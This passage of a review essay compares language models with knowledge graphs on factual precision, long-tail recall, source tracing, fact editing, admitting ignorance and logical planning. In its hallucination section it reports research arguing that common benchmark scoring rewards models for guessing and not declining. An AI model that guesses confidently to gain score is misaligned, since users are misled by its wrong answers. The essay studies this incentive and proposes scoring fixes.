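After the first version of GPTKB, Hu and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would solve the problem of precision. They expected a larger model to push the long tail, where the hallucinations occur, further out. The second version, described in *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), was still far below the standard for graphs. The third, GPTKB 2.0, nearly reached it. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that a human checker rated 94.5% of 200 triples true and 2% false. With a sample of that size, the real figure could be from about 90% to 97%, so GPTKB 2.0 may match YAGO but doesn't reach 99%.

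The table overstates the improvement between versions. The first judge received only five search snippets per triple, which probably explains why it rated so many "plausible". The first two versions also identified entities mainly by name, so a triple about "Munich" could refer to the city or the 2005 film. Version 2.0 gives each entity its own identifier and a short description, and the judge receives the description. When Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) withheld the descriptions from the judge in *GPTKB 2.0*, the share of true triples fell to 80% and the share of false ones rose to 7.7%. The closer comparison is therefore 75.5% true triples for version 1.5 against 80% for version 2.0.

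Much of the rest of the gain came from using unique identifiers, as knowledge graphs have always done, to record which Munich a fact was about. Razniewski and colleagues had complained about this kind of ambiguity in 2021, when GPT-3 completed "Turing was a famous" with "mathematician" but also with "computer" and "code", which relate to the Turing machine.

GPTKB 2.0 cost about two hundredths of a cent per true triple. Hu and colleagues quote a 2018 estimate by Heiko Paulheim of $2 to $6 per triple for graphs that people build by hand, and 1 to 15 cents for automatic methods. The GPTKB figure leaves out the researchers' time, so the real gap is narrower, but it is still very large. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a tool that lets anyone extract a graph using a model and a topic of their choice.

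A broader test than GPTKB, which covered one model, gave similar results. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models in September and October 2026 for everything they could give on 500 random subjects from Wikipedia, then checked the triples against Wikipedia and other web pages. The pages supported 88.7% of the triples from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 84.4% of those from GPT-5.4. As a control, Giordano and Razniewski put triples taken from Wikipedia through the same judge. Only 91.5% passed, even though the judge could consult the Wikipedia articles, so 88.7% is close to the highest score the test can give.

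Models recall facts less accurately when somebody else picks the facts. In late 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), GPT-4o and Claude both scored under 50%. Google later removed near-duplicates and corrected wrong answers to produce the 1,000-question *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) reported that, without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.5% on this set and Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1%.

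Google's FACTS benchmark includes a similar test. Wikipedia supports every answer in the test, according to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), so the models have probably seen the facts in training. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. Claude may have scored low partly because it declined to answer some questions, since some Claude models decline most questions of this kind unless the prompt tells them to guess.

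The best evidence for the newest models comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score runs from −100 to 100, with zero meaning that a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By September 2026, the company's *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-6 Astra first, with 44. Later that autumn, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the highest share of questions correctly, at 68%.

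These percentages are not comparable with YAGO's 95%, because SimpleQA and FACTS deliberately kept questions that models found hard. Ordinary users' questions are presumably easier, but they aren't limited to facts the model would have volunteered. The community's prediction about overall accuracy was correct at the time. It still holds against Google's 99% and for hard questions that someone else has chosen, but the best models are close to YAGO's standard on facts they select themselves.

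### The long tail

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) shows how accuracy changes with the obscurity of the subject. It is an encyclopedia of about 1.3 million articles that models wrote from memory, and GPT-5-mini wrote roughly a million of them. Saeed and Razniewski again started from Vannevar Bush and used the links in each article as the subjects of the next ones. A second model then split a sample of the articles into claims, up to ten per article, and compared the claims with Wikipedia.

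Wikipedia supported 94% of the claims in articles one link away from Bush, though that sample had only ten articles. The figure was 84.6% at two links and 56% at six. For a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, it was 68.4%. In a separate run on the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia subjects, which are mostly famous, it was 86%. PopQA and Head-to-Tail found the same decline in much older models.

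Wikipedia contradicted surprisingly few claims, 1.2% in the random sample and no more than 2% at any distance. The remaining 30.5% were unverifiable. Saeed and Razniewski take this to mean that the model has knowledge that the evaluation can't check. That may be true of some of the claims, but Wikipedia also tends not to contradict invented details about obscure subjects.

LLMpedia's article *International Semantic Web Conference* shows how this can happen. It correctly lists Athens, Vienna and Boston among the conference's past venues, but it also lists Bologna and Cape Town, where the conference has never met. A reference page that lists the real venues doesn't state that the conference never went to Cape Town, so under the open-world assumption a judge could easily mark the error as unverifiable. The true error rate probably lies between 1.2% and 31.7%.

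GPTKB 2.0 gives a more favourable picture of the long tail. Hu and colleagues estimate that 36.8% of its entities aren't in Wikidata, and they could confirm on the web that 90.5% of a sample of these exist, compared with 96% for the graph as a whole. So models do hold some rare entities that Wikidata, the largest public graph, lacks. But GPTKB lacks far more of Wikidata's entities, since it has 1.6 million and Wikidata has over 100 million. Hu and colleagues accept that many rare entities and facts are probably missing from GPTKB.

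Larger models tend to recall facts better. Among the ten models in the *Beyond Questions* test whose developers publish their size, Giordano and Razniewski found a strong correlation (0.81) between the logarithm of parameter count and a score that combines precision and recall. The prediction about the long tail still holds, though larger models have pushed the tail toward rarer facts, as Hu and colleagues expected in 2024.

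### Long lists

Recall is where models remain weakest. In the same test, Giordano and Razniewski compared each model's output with about 110 facts per subject that they had gathered from Wikipedia and the web. No model covered more than 35% of them:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% |

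The smallest of these models, GPT-5 Nano, has the best precision because it offers very few facts. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a companion paper to LLMpedia, describes a model's dominant failure as "silence, not error". This table is better evidence for that than LLMpedia's own figures, which count claims that nobody could check.

Some of the low recall comes from the test itself. The prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts for a popular subject and 5 to 10 for a less popular one, well short of 110 for most subjects. But when Giordano and Razniewski asked GPT-5.4 for progressively more facts, its recall rose from 20.7% to 27.4% and then levelled off, while its precision fell. Some of the low recall also comes from models not returning facts that are stored in their parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 subjects when set to reason briefly, but for only 15 when set to reason at length,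 and its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%.

A model can also recall a fact in one direction but not the other. The first GPTKB contained 318,000 triples naming a person's spouse, but it contained the reverse triple for only 8,000 of them. This is a particular problem for lists. A biography says which awards a person won, but listing an award's winners requires going from the award to every person.

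A current model could probably list most Turing Award winners, because many web pages print the full list. Lists that nobody has written out are harder. GPTKB gets around this by asking about each member separately and then querying the results. Even so, a query to GPTKB 2.0 for members of the eurozone returns 30 entities when there are 21 countries, partly because the graph sometimes treats a country and its government as different things. Hu and colleagues found that the same query returns 365 if entities have only names.

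The prediction about lists has held up best of those about recall, though it has not been proven. Razniewski and colleagues argued that a model's ranking of answers does not show where to stop. This applies when answers are read off the probabilities for a single prompt. A model that writes out a list can stop by itself, but it stops too early.

### Numbers and rare values

The sceptics turned out to be most wrong about numbers. In 2023 the models in the Wikidata experiment couldn't produce a single correct year. Gemini 3 Pro has since reached 72.1% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of questions that people chose because models found them hard. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, 22% of the answers are dates and 19% are other numbers. Even if all of Gemini 3 Pro's mistakes fell on these questions, it would have answered more than a quarter of them correctly, and the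 real share is almost certainly much higher.

GPTKB 2.0 suggests the same. About 59% of its triples end in a plain value, such as a date, a number or a phrase. Since the human checker found 94.5% of the sampled triples true, roughly nine in ten of the plain values would be right even if every error were among them. This estimate again excludes values the model did not give.

Models still get some exact values wrong or give inconsistent ones. The first GPTKB has several entries for the river Elbe under slightly different names, and lists its length as 1,094 kilometres in three of them and 1,091 in two. Hu and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with a Llama model on the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever, and both gave a birth date that disagreed with Wikipedia. Razniewski and colleagues had written that rare values were "bound to produce errors" if a model stores them only in its parameters. They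 were right that some errors would remain, but they also concluded that such values would generally need explicit storage, and a large model now gets most dates right for well-known people and places without such storage.

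## Citing sources, correcting errors and admitting ignorance

Even if a language model recalled 99% of facts correctly, its users might still be unable to trace the source of any fact, correct the other 1%, or tell which answers were wrong. In 2021, Razniewski and colleagues claimed that language models have all three problems. The three claims have since fared differently.

### Where a fact came from

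A bare triple has no room for its source. Wikidata therefore gives every statement its own identifier, so that editors can attach references to it, typically the work that states the fact, a web address and the date an editor looked it up. Many statements have no references, and a reference proves only that somebody published the claim, but a doubtful reader can use it to check the claim. True statements need references too. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of Turing's engagement to Joan Clarke, which may puzzle a reader who knows that he was homosexual.

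A model's parameters have no such reference field, but researchers can search the training text after the model has answered. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) did this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose public training data total 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

Their program looks for stretches of the answer that appear word for word in that text. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in their test, contains about 105,000 stretches, too many to scan trillions of tokens for each one. Liu and colleagues therefore sort every position in the training text by the words that follow it, as a dictionary sorts its entries. A search can then keep halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries. The program needs only one search per starting point in the answer, because the nearest neighbours in the sorted list include the longest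 match. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, about one for every twenty tokens, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well their wording fits the question and answer. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds.

When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the program highlighted the phrase and listed web pages containing it. The user can usually follow the address to the original page and judge whether it is trustworthy. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of the answer, or even as evidence for it. A page can contain the words of a claim while denying it.

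Matching exact words also fails when the model has reworded its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the text into short fragments that many documents share, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first. The same problem presumably affects ordinary prose, since a model can state a person's birthplace in many ways.

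Fact tracing, a separate line of research, looks for the cause. *TRAK* (2023) defines it as identifying the training examples that cause a model to generate a given fact. In the benchmark it uses, researchers train a model further on a set of abstracts, pick out the facts that the model gets right only after this training, and check whether a tracing method retrieves the abstracts that state them. This design ensures that the extra training made the difference, but the abstract that states a fact most plainly may not be the one responsible. Classical methods estimate each example's influence from the size and direction of the change it makes to the parameters, and Liu and colleagues consider these methods unworkable for trillions of tokens.

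If OpenAI had run a search like OLMoTrace's on its own training data after GPT-3's "Warrington" error, it might well have found the reports of the plaque. The search couldn't have shown that those reports caused the error, so a curator who deleted them would have been guessing. The 2021 claim that nobody can trace a model's output to documents was too strong, but nobody can yet show which documents caused an output. Outsiders also can't trace the output of a model whose developer keeps the training data private.

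### The references chatbots print

Most users encounter provenance as a reference in a chatbot's answer. A model without search writes references by predicting tokens, as it does all its text, so it can produce a convincing title, author and year for a paper that doesn't exist. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli (2024) asked three models to find the studies used in published reviews of shoulder surgery, and counted a reference as invented if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. By that rule, GPT-3.5 invented 39.6% of its references, GPT-4 28.6% and Google's Bard 91.4%.

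Those models are long out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 experiment in which 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, and Queen and Zou class the finding as expired. The subject of the question also affects how often models invent citations. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a paper on how to study hallucinations, cites a 2025 result that only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were hallucinated when the questions concerned settled science.

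Fabricated references have meanwhile become more common in the scientific literature. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports figures from a group led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University. In 2023 one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference, in 2025 one in 458, and in 2026 one in 277. The two trends are compatible because far more authors now write with these tools, some of them use weaker models or switch search off, and a paper published in 2026 may contain text that a model wrote a year or more earlier.

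An assistant that searches the web cites pages it has retrieved, so the pages usually exist, but they may not support the sentences they are attached to. In a 2025 study of medical questions in *Nature Communications*, Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues found that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search had no support in the sources it gave. Later that year, journalists graded about 3,000 answers about the news from four assistants for the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, and found serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or misleading attribution, in 31% of them. Newer models have replaced those tested in both studies, and Queen and Zou found that most of the 50 published claims they retested had faded or weakened substantially within 15 months, so these percentages have probably fallen.

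Even a perfect score on such tests would leave the cause of the answer unknown. Suppose an assistant states that Turing died in Wilmslow and links to a biography. The model may have taken the town from the biography, or it may have produced the town from its parameters, with the link only confirming it. One way to find out is to change the town in the retrieved page and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the model did not take it from the page. A supporting page is enough for a reader who wants to check the fact, but an engineer who wants to stop the assistant repeating an error needs to know the cause, since correcting the page will do nothing if the error is in the parameters.

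### Correcting one fact

An editor who finds Paris entered as Turing's birthplace in a knowledge graph replaces one triple, and Wikidata keeps the old version in the page's history. Nobody has to find and manually correct the conclusions that depended on the birthplace, although a system that stores derived triples has to recompute them.

Razniewski and colleagues thought that making the same correction in a model would take either major retraining or a list of explicit exceptions, and that the list would amount to "reverting to a KB". Other researchers were already looking for a way to change only the parameters that hold the fact. The best-known method comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues.

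The researchers begin by locating the fact in the model. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and they record the numbers computed at every layer. They run the sentence again with random noise added to the numbers that stand for "Space Needle", and the model no longer gives that answer. Then they repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring the recorded numbers at a single place. If this brings "Seattle" back, they infer that the restored place helps to retrieve the fact. The strongest effects came in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

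They then edit one of those layers by treating its matrix of parameters, W, as a lookup table. A list of numbers k stands for the subject, and multiplying W by k yields another list that carries information about it. The researchers compute a replacement, v*, that would make the model give the new answer, and alter W so that it returns v* for k. In its simplest form the change is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

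Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. Multiplying it by another subject's key, k′, gives the old result plus the same correction scaled by kᵀk′ / kᵀk, which measures how much the two keys overlap. If the overlap is zero, the result for the other subject doesn't change. If it is 0.1, a tenth of the correction meant for the Space Needle leaks into what the layer returns for, say, the Eiffel Tower. Meng and colleagues weight the formula to keep the leakage small on typical text, but they can't eliminate it, because the layer handles far more subjects than it has independent directions to keep them apart. In a triple store, changing one row leaves the others as they were.

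Tests of edited models have found several problems. Peter Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that the layer where tracing locates a fact is almost no help in predicting which layer is best to edit, which undercuts the reason for locating the fact first. Also in 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether about 5,000 edits carried over to related facts. After an edit that gives someone a new brother, for instance, a model should also change its answers about that person's family. The editing methods mostly failed at this, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. In 2024 Wanli Yang and colleagues reported that a single edit can sometimes wreck a model's performance on unrelated tasks, which they called the butterfly effect.

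Semantic Web researchers have also taken up the problem. Sequeda records that *Unveiling the Butterfly Effect in Knowledge Editing*, which uses a knowledge graph for the analysis, won best poster at ISWC 2025. A graph is useful here because it lists the facts that surround the edited one. After an edit to Turing's birthplace, a tester can follow the triples outward from Turing and from London, ask the model about each neighbour, and find damage that a test of the edited fact alone would miss.

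Most of these experiments used models that are small and old by current standards, so they are weak evidence about how a frontier model would respond. The leakage, however, follows from the arithmetic and applies wherever many facts share the same parameters. Developers tend to put a correction where the model will read it, in the prompt or in a document it retrieves. Cohen's result favours that choice, which amounts to the list of exceptions that Razniewski and colleagues described. It works as long as the software fetches the correction when the question comes up. Otherwise the model can still use the wrong fact, which remains in its parameters.

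### Saying "I don't know"

Wikidata's editors use a "no value" statement to record that Turing had no spouse. The statement applies the closed-world assumption to one relation of one person and leaves the rest of the graph open. The reliability of such statements depends on how careful the editors are, and a graph has them only where somebody thought of the question.

Razniewski and colleagues claimed that models "inherently lack awareness" of cases like this, since a model assigns some probability to every continuation. Later research on the internals of a model casts doubt on the word "inherently". Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) describes Anthropic's research on one of its models, which had a circuit for "I don't know" that was on by default. A signal for familiar names switched it off. Sometimes the signal fired for a name the model had met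 without learning the fact in question, and the model then made something up. So the model had some internal sign of its limits, but that sign tracked whether the name was familiar, while users need to know whether the model has learned the fact.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) is the most influential account of why models guess. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The team asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

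Part of their argument is about the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Imagine a simpler task, in which a program sees statements, half of them true and half random errors, and has to label each one as valid or not. Any language model can do this, by labelling a statement valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's errors in writing are tied to its errors in labelling:

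error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in labelling − (valid responses ÷ erroneous responses) − δ

A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the middle term is about half a percent. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities match real frequencies, and ordinary training drives it towards zero. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, no program can tell right dates from wrong ones for that person better than by chance. It will be wrong half the time, and the formula then puts the model's error rate when it writes an answer close to 100%.

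This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after this stage of training. The estimate builds on a method of Alan Turing's that uses the share of a sample seen only once to predict how much remains unseen.

Repetition isn't the whole explanation, however. In the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe that most publications are mentioned many times, on authors' web pages and in other papers' references, yet models became notorious for inventing publications. They suggest that a neural network stores titles poorly and less reliably than a database, which is close to the argument for knowledge graphs.

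Kalai and colleagues do not conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Their preprint describes a program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. Like a knowledge graph, the program has limited coverage.

The later stages of training could teach a model to decline, and the other part of the argument explains why they do so only to some extent. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so even a blind guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point more, on average, than declining. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose between models partly by these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

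The remedy they propose is to make wrong answers cost something and to state the cost in the question. If the designer wants answers only above a confidence t, a wrong answer should cost t/(1−t) points. For t = 0.75 the cost is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint prints 2 at this point, which is a slip.) A model with confidence p then expects

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

points from answering. This is above zero only when p is more than 0.75.

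| Confidence in the answer | Expected score, wrong answers free | Expected score, wrong answers cost 3 | Better choice when they cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (blind guess at a birthday) | 0.003 | −2.99 | Decline |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | Decline |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

The *Nature* paper tests the idea on the SimpleQA questions. As a safeguard, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each question twice, judge whether the answers agreed, and decline if they did not. They report accuracy and a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The shares below are calculated from those two figures and are accurate to within about a point.

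| Model | Right / wrong / declined, as released | Right / wrong / declined, with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions included a warning that a wrong answer would lose a point, the models guessed less without any safeguard. The share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones rose from 5% to 18% for GPT-5 and from 2% to 22% for Grok 4.

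That result shows that a model can take the stakes into account, but not that it judges its own confidence well. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. How well a rule for when to answer works depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. The preprint reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its success rate closely after the first stage of training and much less closely after the later ones. Another gap, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that users seldom say how sure they want an answer to be.

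Some leaderboards have begun to penalize errors. AA-Omniscience deducts a point for each wrong answer, which in Kalai's terms sets t at 0.5. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, a name that misleads many readers. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so it measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. According to the blog Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%, which means it got 37% of all questions wrong and declined or only partly answered about 6%. The rate was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, so Claude was much more likely to decline.

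Newer models do better. Gemini 4 Carbon's score implies at most 23% wrong answers, and GPT-6 Astra's at most 28%. On questions chosen to be hard, the best models still give wrong answers more often than a knowledge graph curator would tolerate, but they are getting better at declining to answer when they don't know.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that accuracy can never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer, but that a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer them. Benchmarks such as SimpleQA test this only indirectly, because all their questions have answers and a model that doesn't know the answer should say "I don't know". That response would be an error if the question were who Turing's wife was, or who was the first woman on the moon, because the correct reply is that there was no such person. A model can learn this about Turing from text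 that says he never married. Many other absences have never been written down, so neither a model nor a knowledge graph has evidence of them.

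## Whether language models can reason logically

A system can have its facts right and still draw the wrong conclusion from them, like the model that counted the Italian-born Silvio Micali as a Latin American winner of the Turing Award. KR researchers made two claims about such errors, often without distinguishing them. The first was that programs trained to predict text reason badly, and the second was that these programs offer no guarantee that a conclusion follows from its premises. Test scores can refute only the first claim, because a model that has passed every test so far may still draw an invalid conclusion in the next one, which a sound reasoner can't do.

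Knowledge representation researchers designed some of the best-known tests of the first claim so that programs that relied only on word statistics would fail.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Around 2010 the KR researcher Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made of paired sentences that differ in a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", the word "it" means the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small", "it" means the suitcase. The test is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis has a similar pair about a city council that refuses demonstrators a permit. Grammar doesn't settle what the pronoun refers to, so Levesque expected that a program would need commonsense knowledge, such as knowledge of objects and containers.

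The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random, so any rule that ignores the changed word, such as choosing the nearest noun, is right only half the time. Levesque also ruled out sentences that can be solved by word association. A sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it was going so fast" fails this condition, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Guessing scores 50% and people score about 95%.

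*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts the history of the challenge, which Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who both worked on the paper, had built with Levesque. In the only competition, in 2016, six programs attempted 60 similar pronoun problems, and the best scored 58%. Most of the others relied on explicit knowledge that covered only the published examples, and they did no better than chance. Systems based on BERT were still at chance level in 2018. A language model reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences in May 2019, and another reached 90.1% that November, after extra training on problems of the same type.

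Kocijan and colleagues conclude that solving these sentences is no substitute for a test of commonsense reasoning. Others had predicted this outcome early on, which weakens the charge that Kocijan and colleagues changed the standard after models met it. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would lead to clever brute-force techniques and no understanding. Simple word statistics were also enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences, and models may have picked up some of the answers from their training text. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues corrected for such problems, scores dropped significantly.

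Passing the challenge is therefore weak evidence that models have common sense in general. It is good evidence against the belief that only a program with explicit knowledge could pass, and the programs that had such knowledge failed. Delgrande and colleagues admit that KR has no broad commonsense reasoner to offer instead, and that researchers arguably still don't know how to fully represent and reason with a statement as simple as "birds normally fly".

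### Subclasses and entailment

Much of the work of reasoners is a narrower task called subsumption, working out that one class falls under another. *Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) turned the subclass axioms of several ontologies into test questions, some about named classes and others about complex classes built from simpler ones. Language models of the time encoded less background knowledge of these relations than of ordinary inferences between sentences, but they improved significantly when given a small number of examples.

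That experiment mixes what a model knows about a domain with how well it reasons. *Can Large Language Models Understand DL-Lite Ontologies?* (2024) separates the two by putting the ontology's axioms in the prompt. The researchers used HermiT, a conventional reasoner, to work out what followed from the axioms, then asked language models about the same conclusions. The models usually did well on subclass relations. They also did well at deciding which individuals belong to which classes, which requires the data as well as the axioms, but only when the whole input was fairly small. Editors of SNOMED CT, which has 350,000 concepts, need a tool that can handle much larger inputs.

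Entailment tests use the same sort of question in ordinary language. A program reads a premise and a conclusion and decides whether the premise entails the conclusion, contradicts it or leaves it open. If several men are playing football, then some men are playing a sport, but the reverse doesn't follow. The critics in the survey by Pan and colleagues doubted, in their example about dogs and animals, that models could tell the two directions apart.

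Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reports that models do very well on entailment questions that resemble their training data, but that their scores fall quickly on questions that don't. He infers that they recognise patterns and do not reason deeply. The falling scores show that a model depends on its training data, but they don't show how much of its success comes from familiarity. Planning researchers have run a better experiment, which keeps the logic of a problem fixed and removes everything familiar about it.

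Small models' results also shouldn't be used to judge the largest models. In *Investigating Language Model Capabilities to Represent and Process Formal Knowledge*, Abi Akl (2025) opens a doctoral project on ontology engineering by stating that recent advances have not hidden language models' shortcomings in reasoning. The project's experiments use small models, chosen because they cost less to run and are private. They draw on FOLIO, a collection of short stories whose conclusions people have marked as true, false or uncertain. In one item, the premises are that some affection is love and some love is positive, and the conclusion is that some affection is positive. The conclusion sounds right but doesn't follow, because the love that is positive may not be the love that is affection. Abi Akl found that small models could do such problems about as well when a compact logical notation replaced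 the English.

### Planning before and after reasoning models

Planning is a classic knowledge representation problem. A planner receives a starting state, a list of permitted actions and a goal, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and others built PlanBench in 2022 to test whether language models could do this. Its best-known part uses Blocksworld, where the planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. The standard set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, and each takes between 2 and 16 steps.

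A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, gives the actions and relations misleading names but keeps the logic the same. A conventional planner uses only the logical structure, so the new names don't affect it.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that the best ordinary model solved 62.6% of the plain problems and 0.8% of the disguised ones. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems even when the prompt explained how to translate them back. This was the sceptics' strongest evidence, since a program that followed the logic would do equally well on both versions.

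That September OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. Valmeekam and colleagues found that it solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only 23.6% of 110 larger problems with 6 to 20 blocks. It took 40 seconds per problem and cost $42 per hundred problems. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

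Reasoning models differ from earlier ones mainly in an additional stage of training. The developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises. In a method called reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem many times, writing out its steps, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of steps that led to right answers more probable. OpenAI did not publish the details of o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek later described such training for its model R1.

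Writing out steps helps because a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. A model that has to give a sixteen-step plan straight away can do very little calculation to work it out. If it first writes down where every block stands after each move, it can use those positions to choose the next move. However, the model still produces each step by predicting text, whereas a reasoner takes only steps that its rules allow.

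Newer models can score close to the maximum on PlanBench, but the improvement isn't uniform. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash on its own averaged 97% on four PlanBench sets, including the disguised version of Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with a planning pipeline.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test with 360 new problems, generated in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition so that no model could have seen them in training. Some of the Blocksworld problems have hundreds of blocks and need more than a thousand steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem.

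| Test | Solver | Solved, familiar names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench Blocksworld, 600 problems | Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| | o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| | Fast Downward (planner) | 100% | 100% |
| Competition domains, 360 problems | GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 5.6% | 0% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 25.8% |
| | GPT-5 | 56.9% | 42.2% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.1% | 64.2% |
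| | Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 65.0% | 65.0% |

On problems with familiar names, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu, one of the best conventional planners and the winner of one of the competition's tracks in 2023. Gemini solved more problems overall, but results varied widely by domain. It solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches, compared with the planner's 23, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, compared with the planner's 31. Gemini also used far more computing power than the planners, which each ran on one processor core.

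Gemini's written steps show that even with random names, it often recognised a domain, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, from its structure alone, and it may have met similar problems in training. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total when the names were random. This result counts against Lappin, who draws the same conclusion about planning as about entailment. A critic can still call this elaborate pattern matching, but the phrase then no longer predicts what models will fail to do.

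### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

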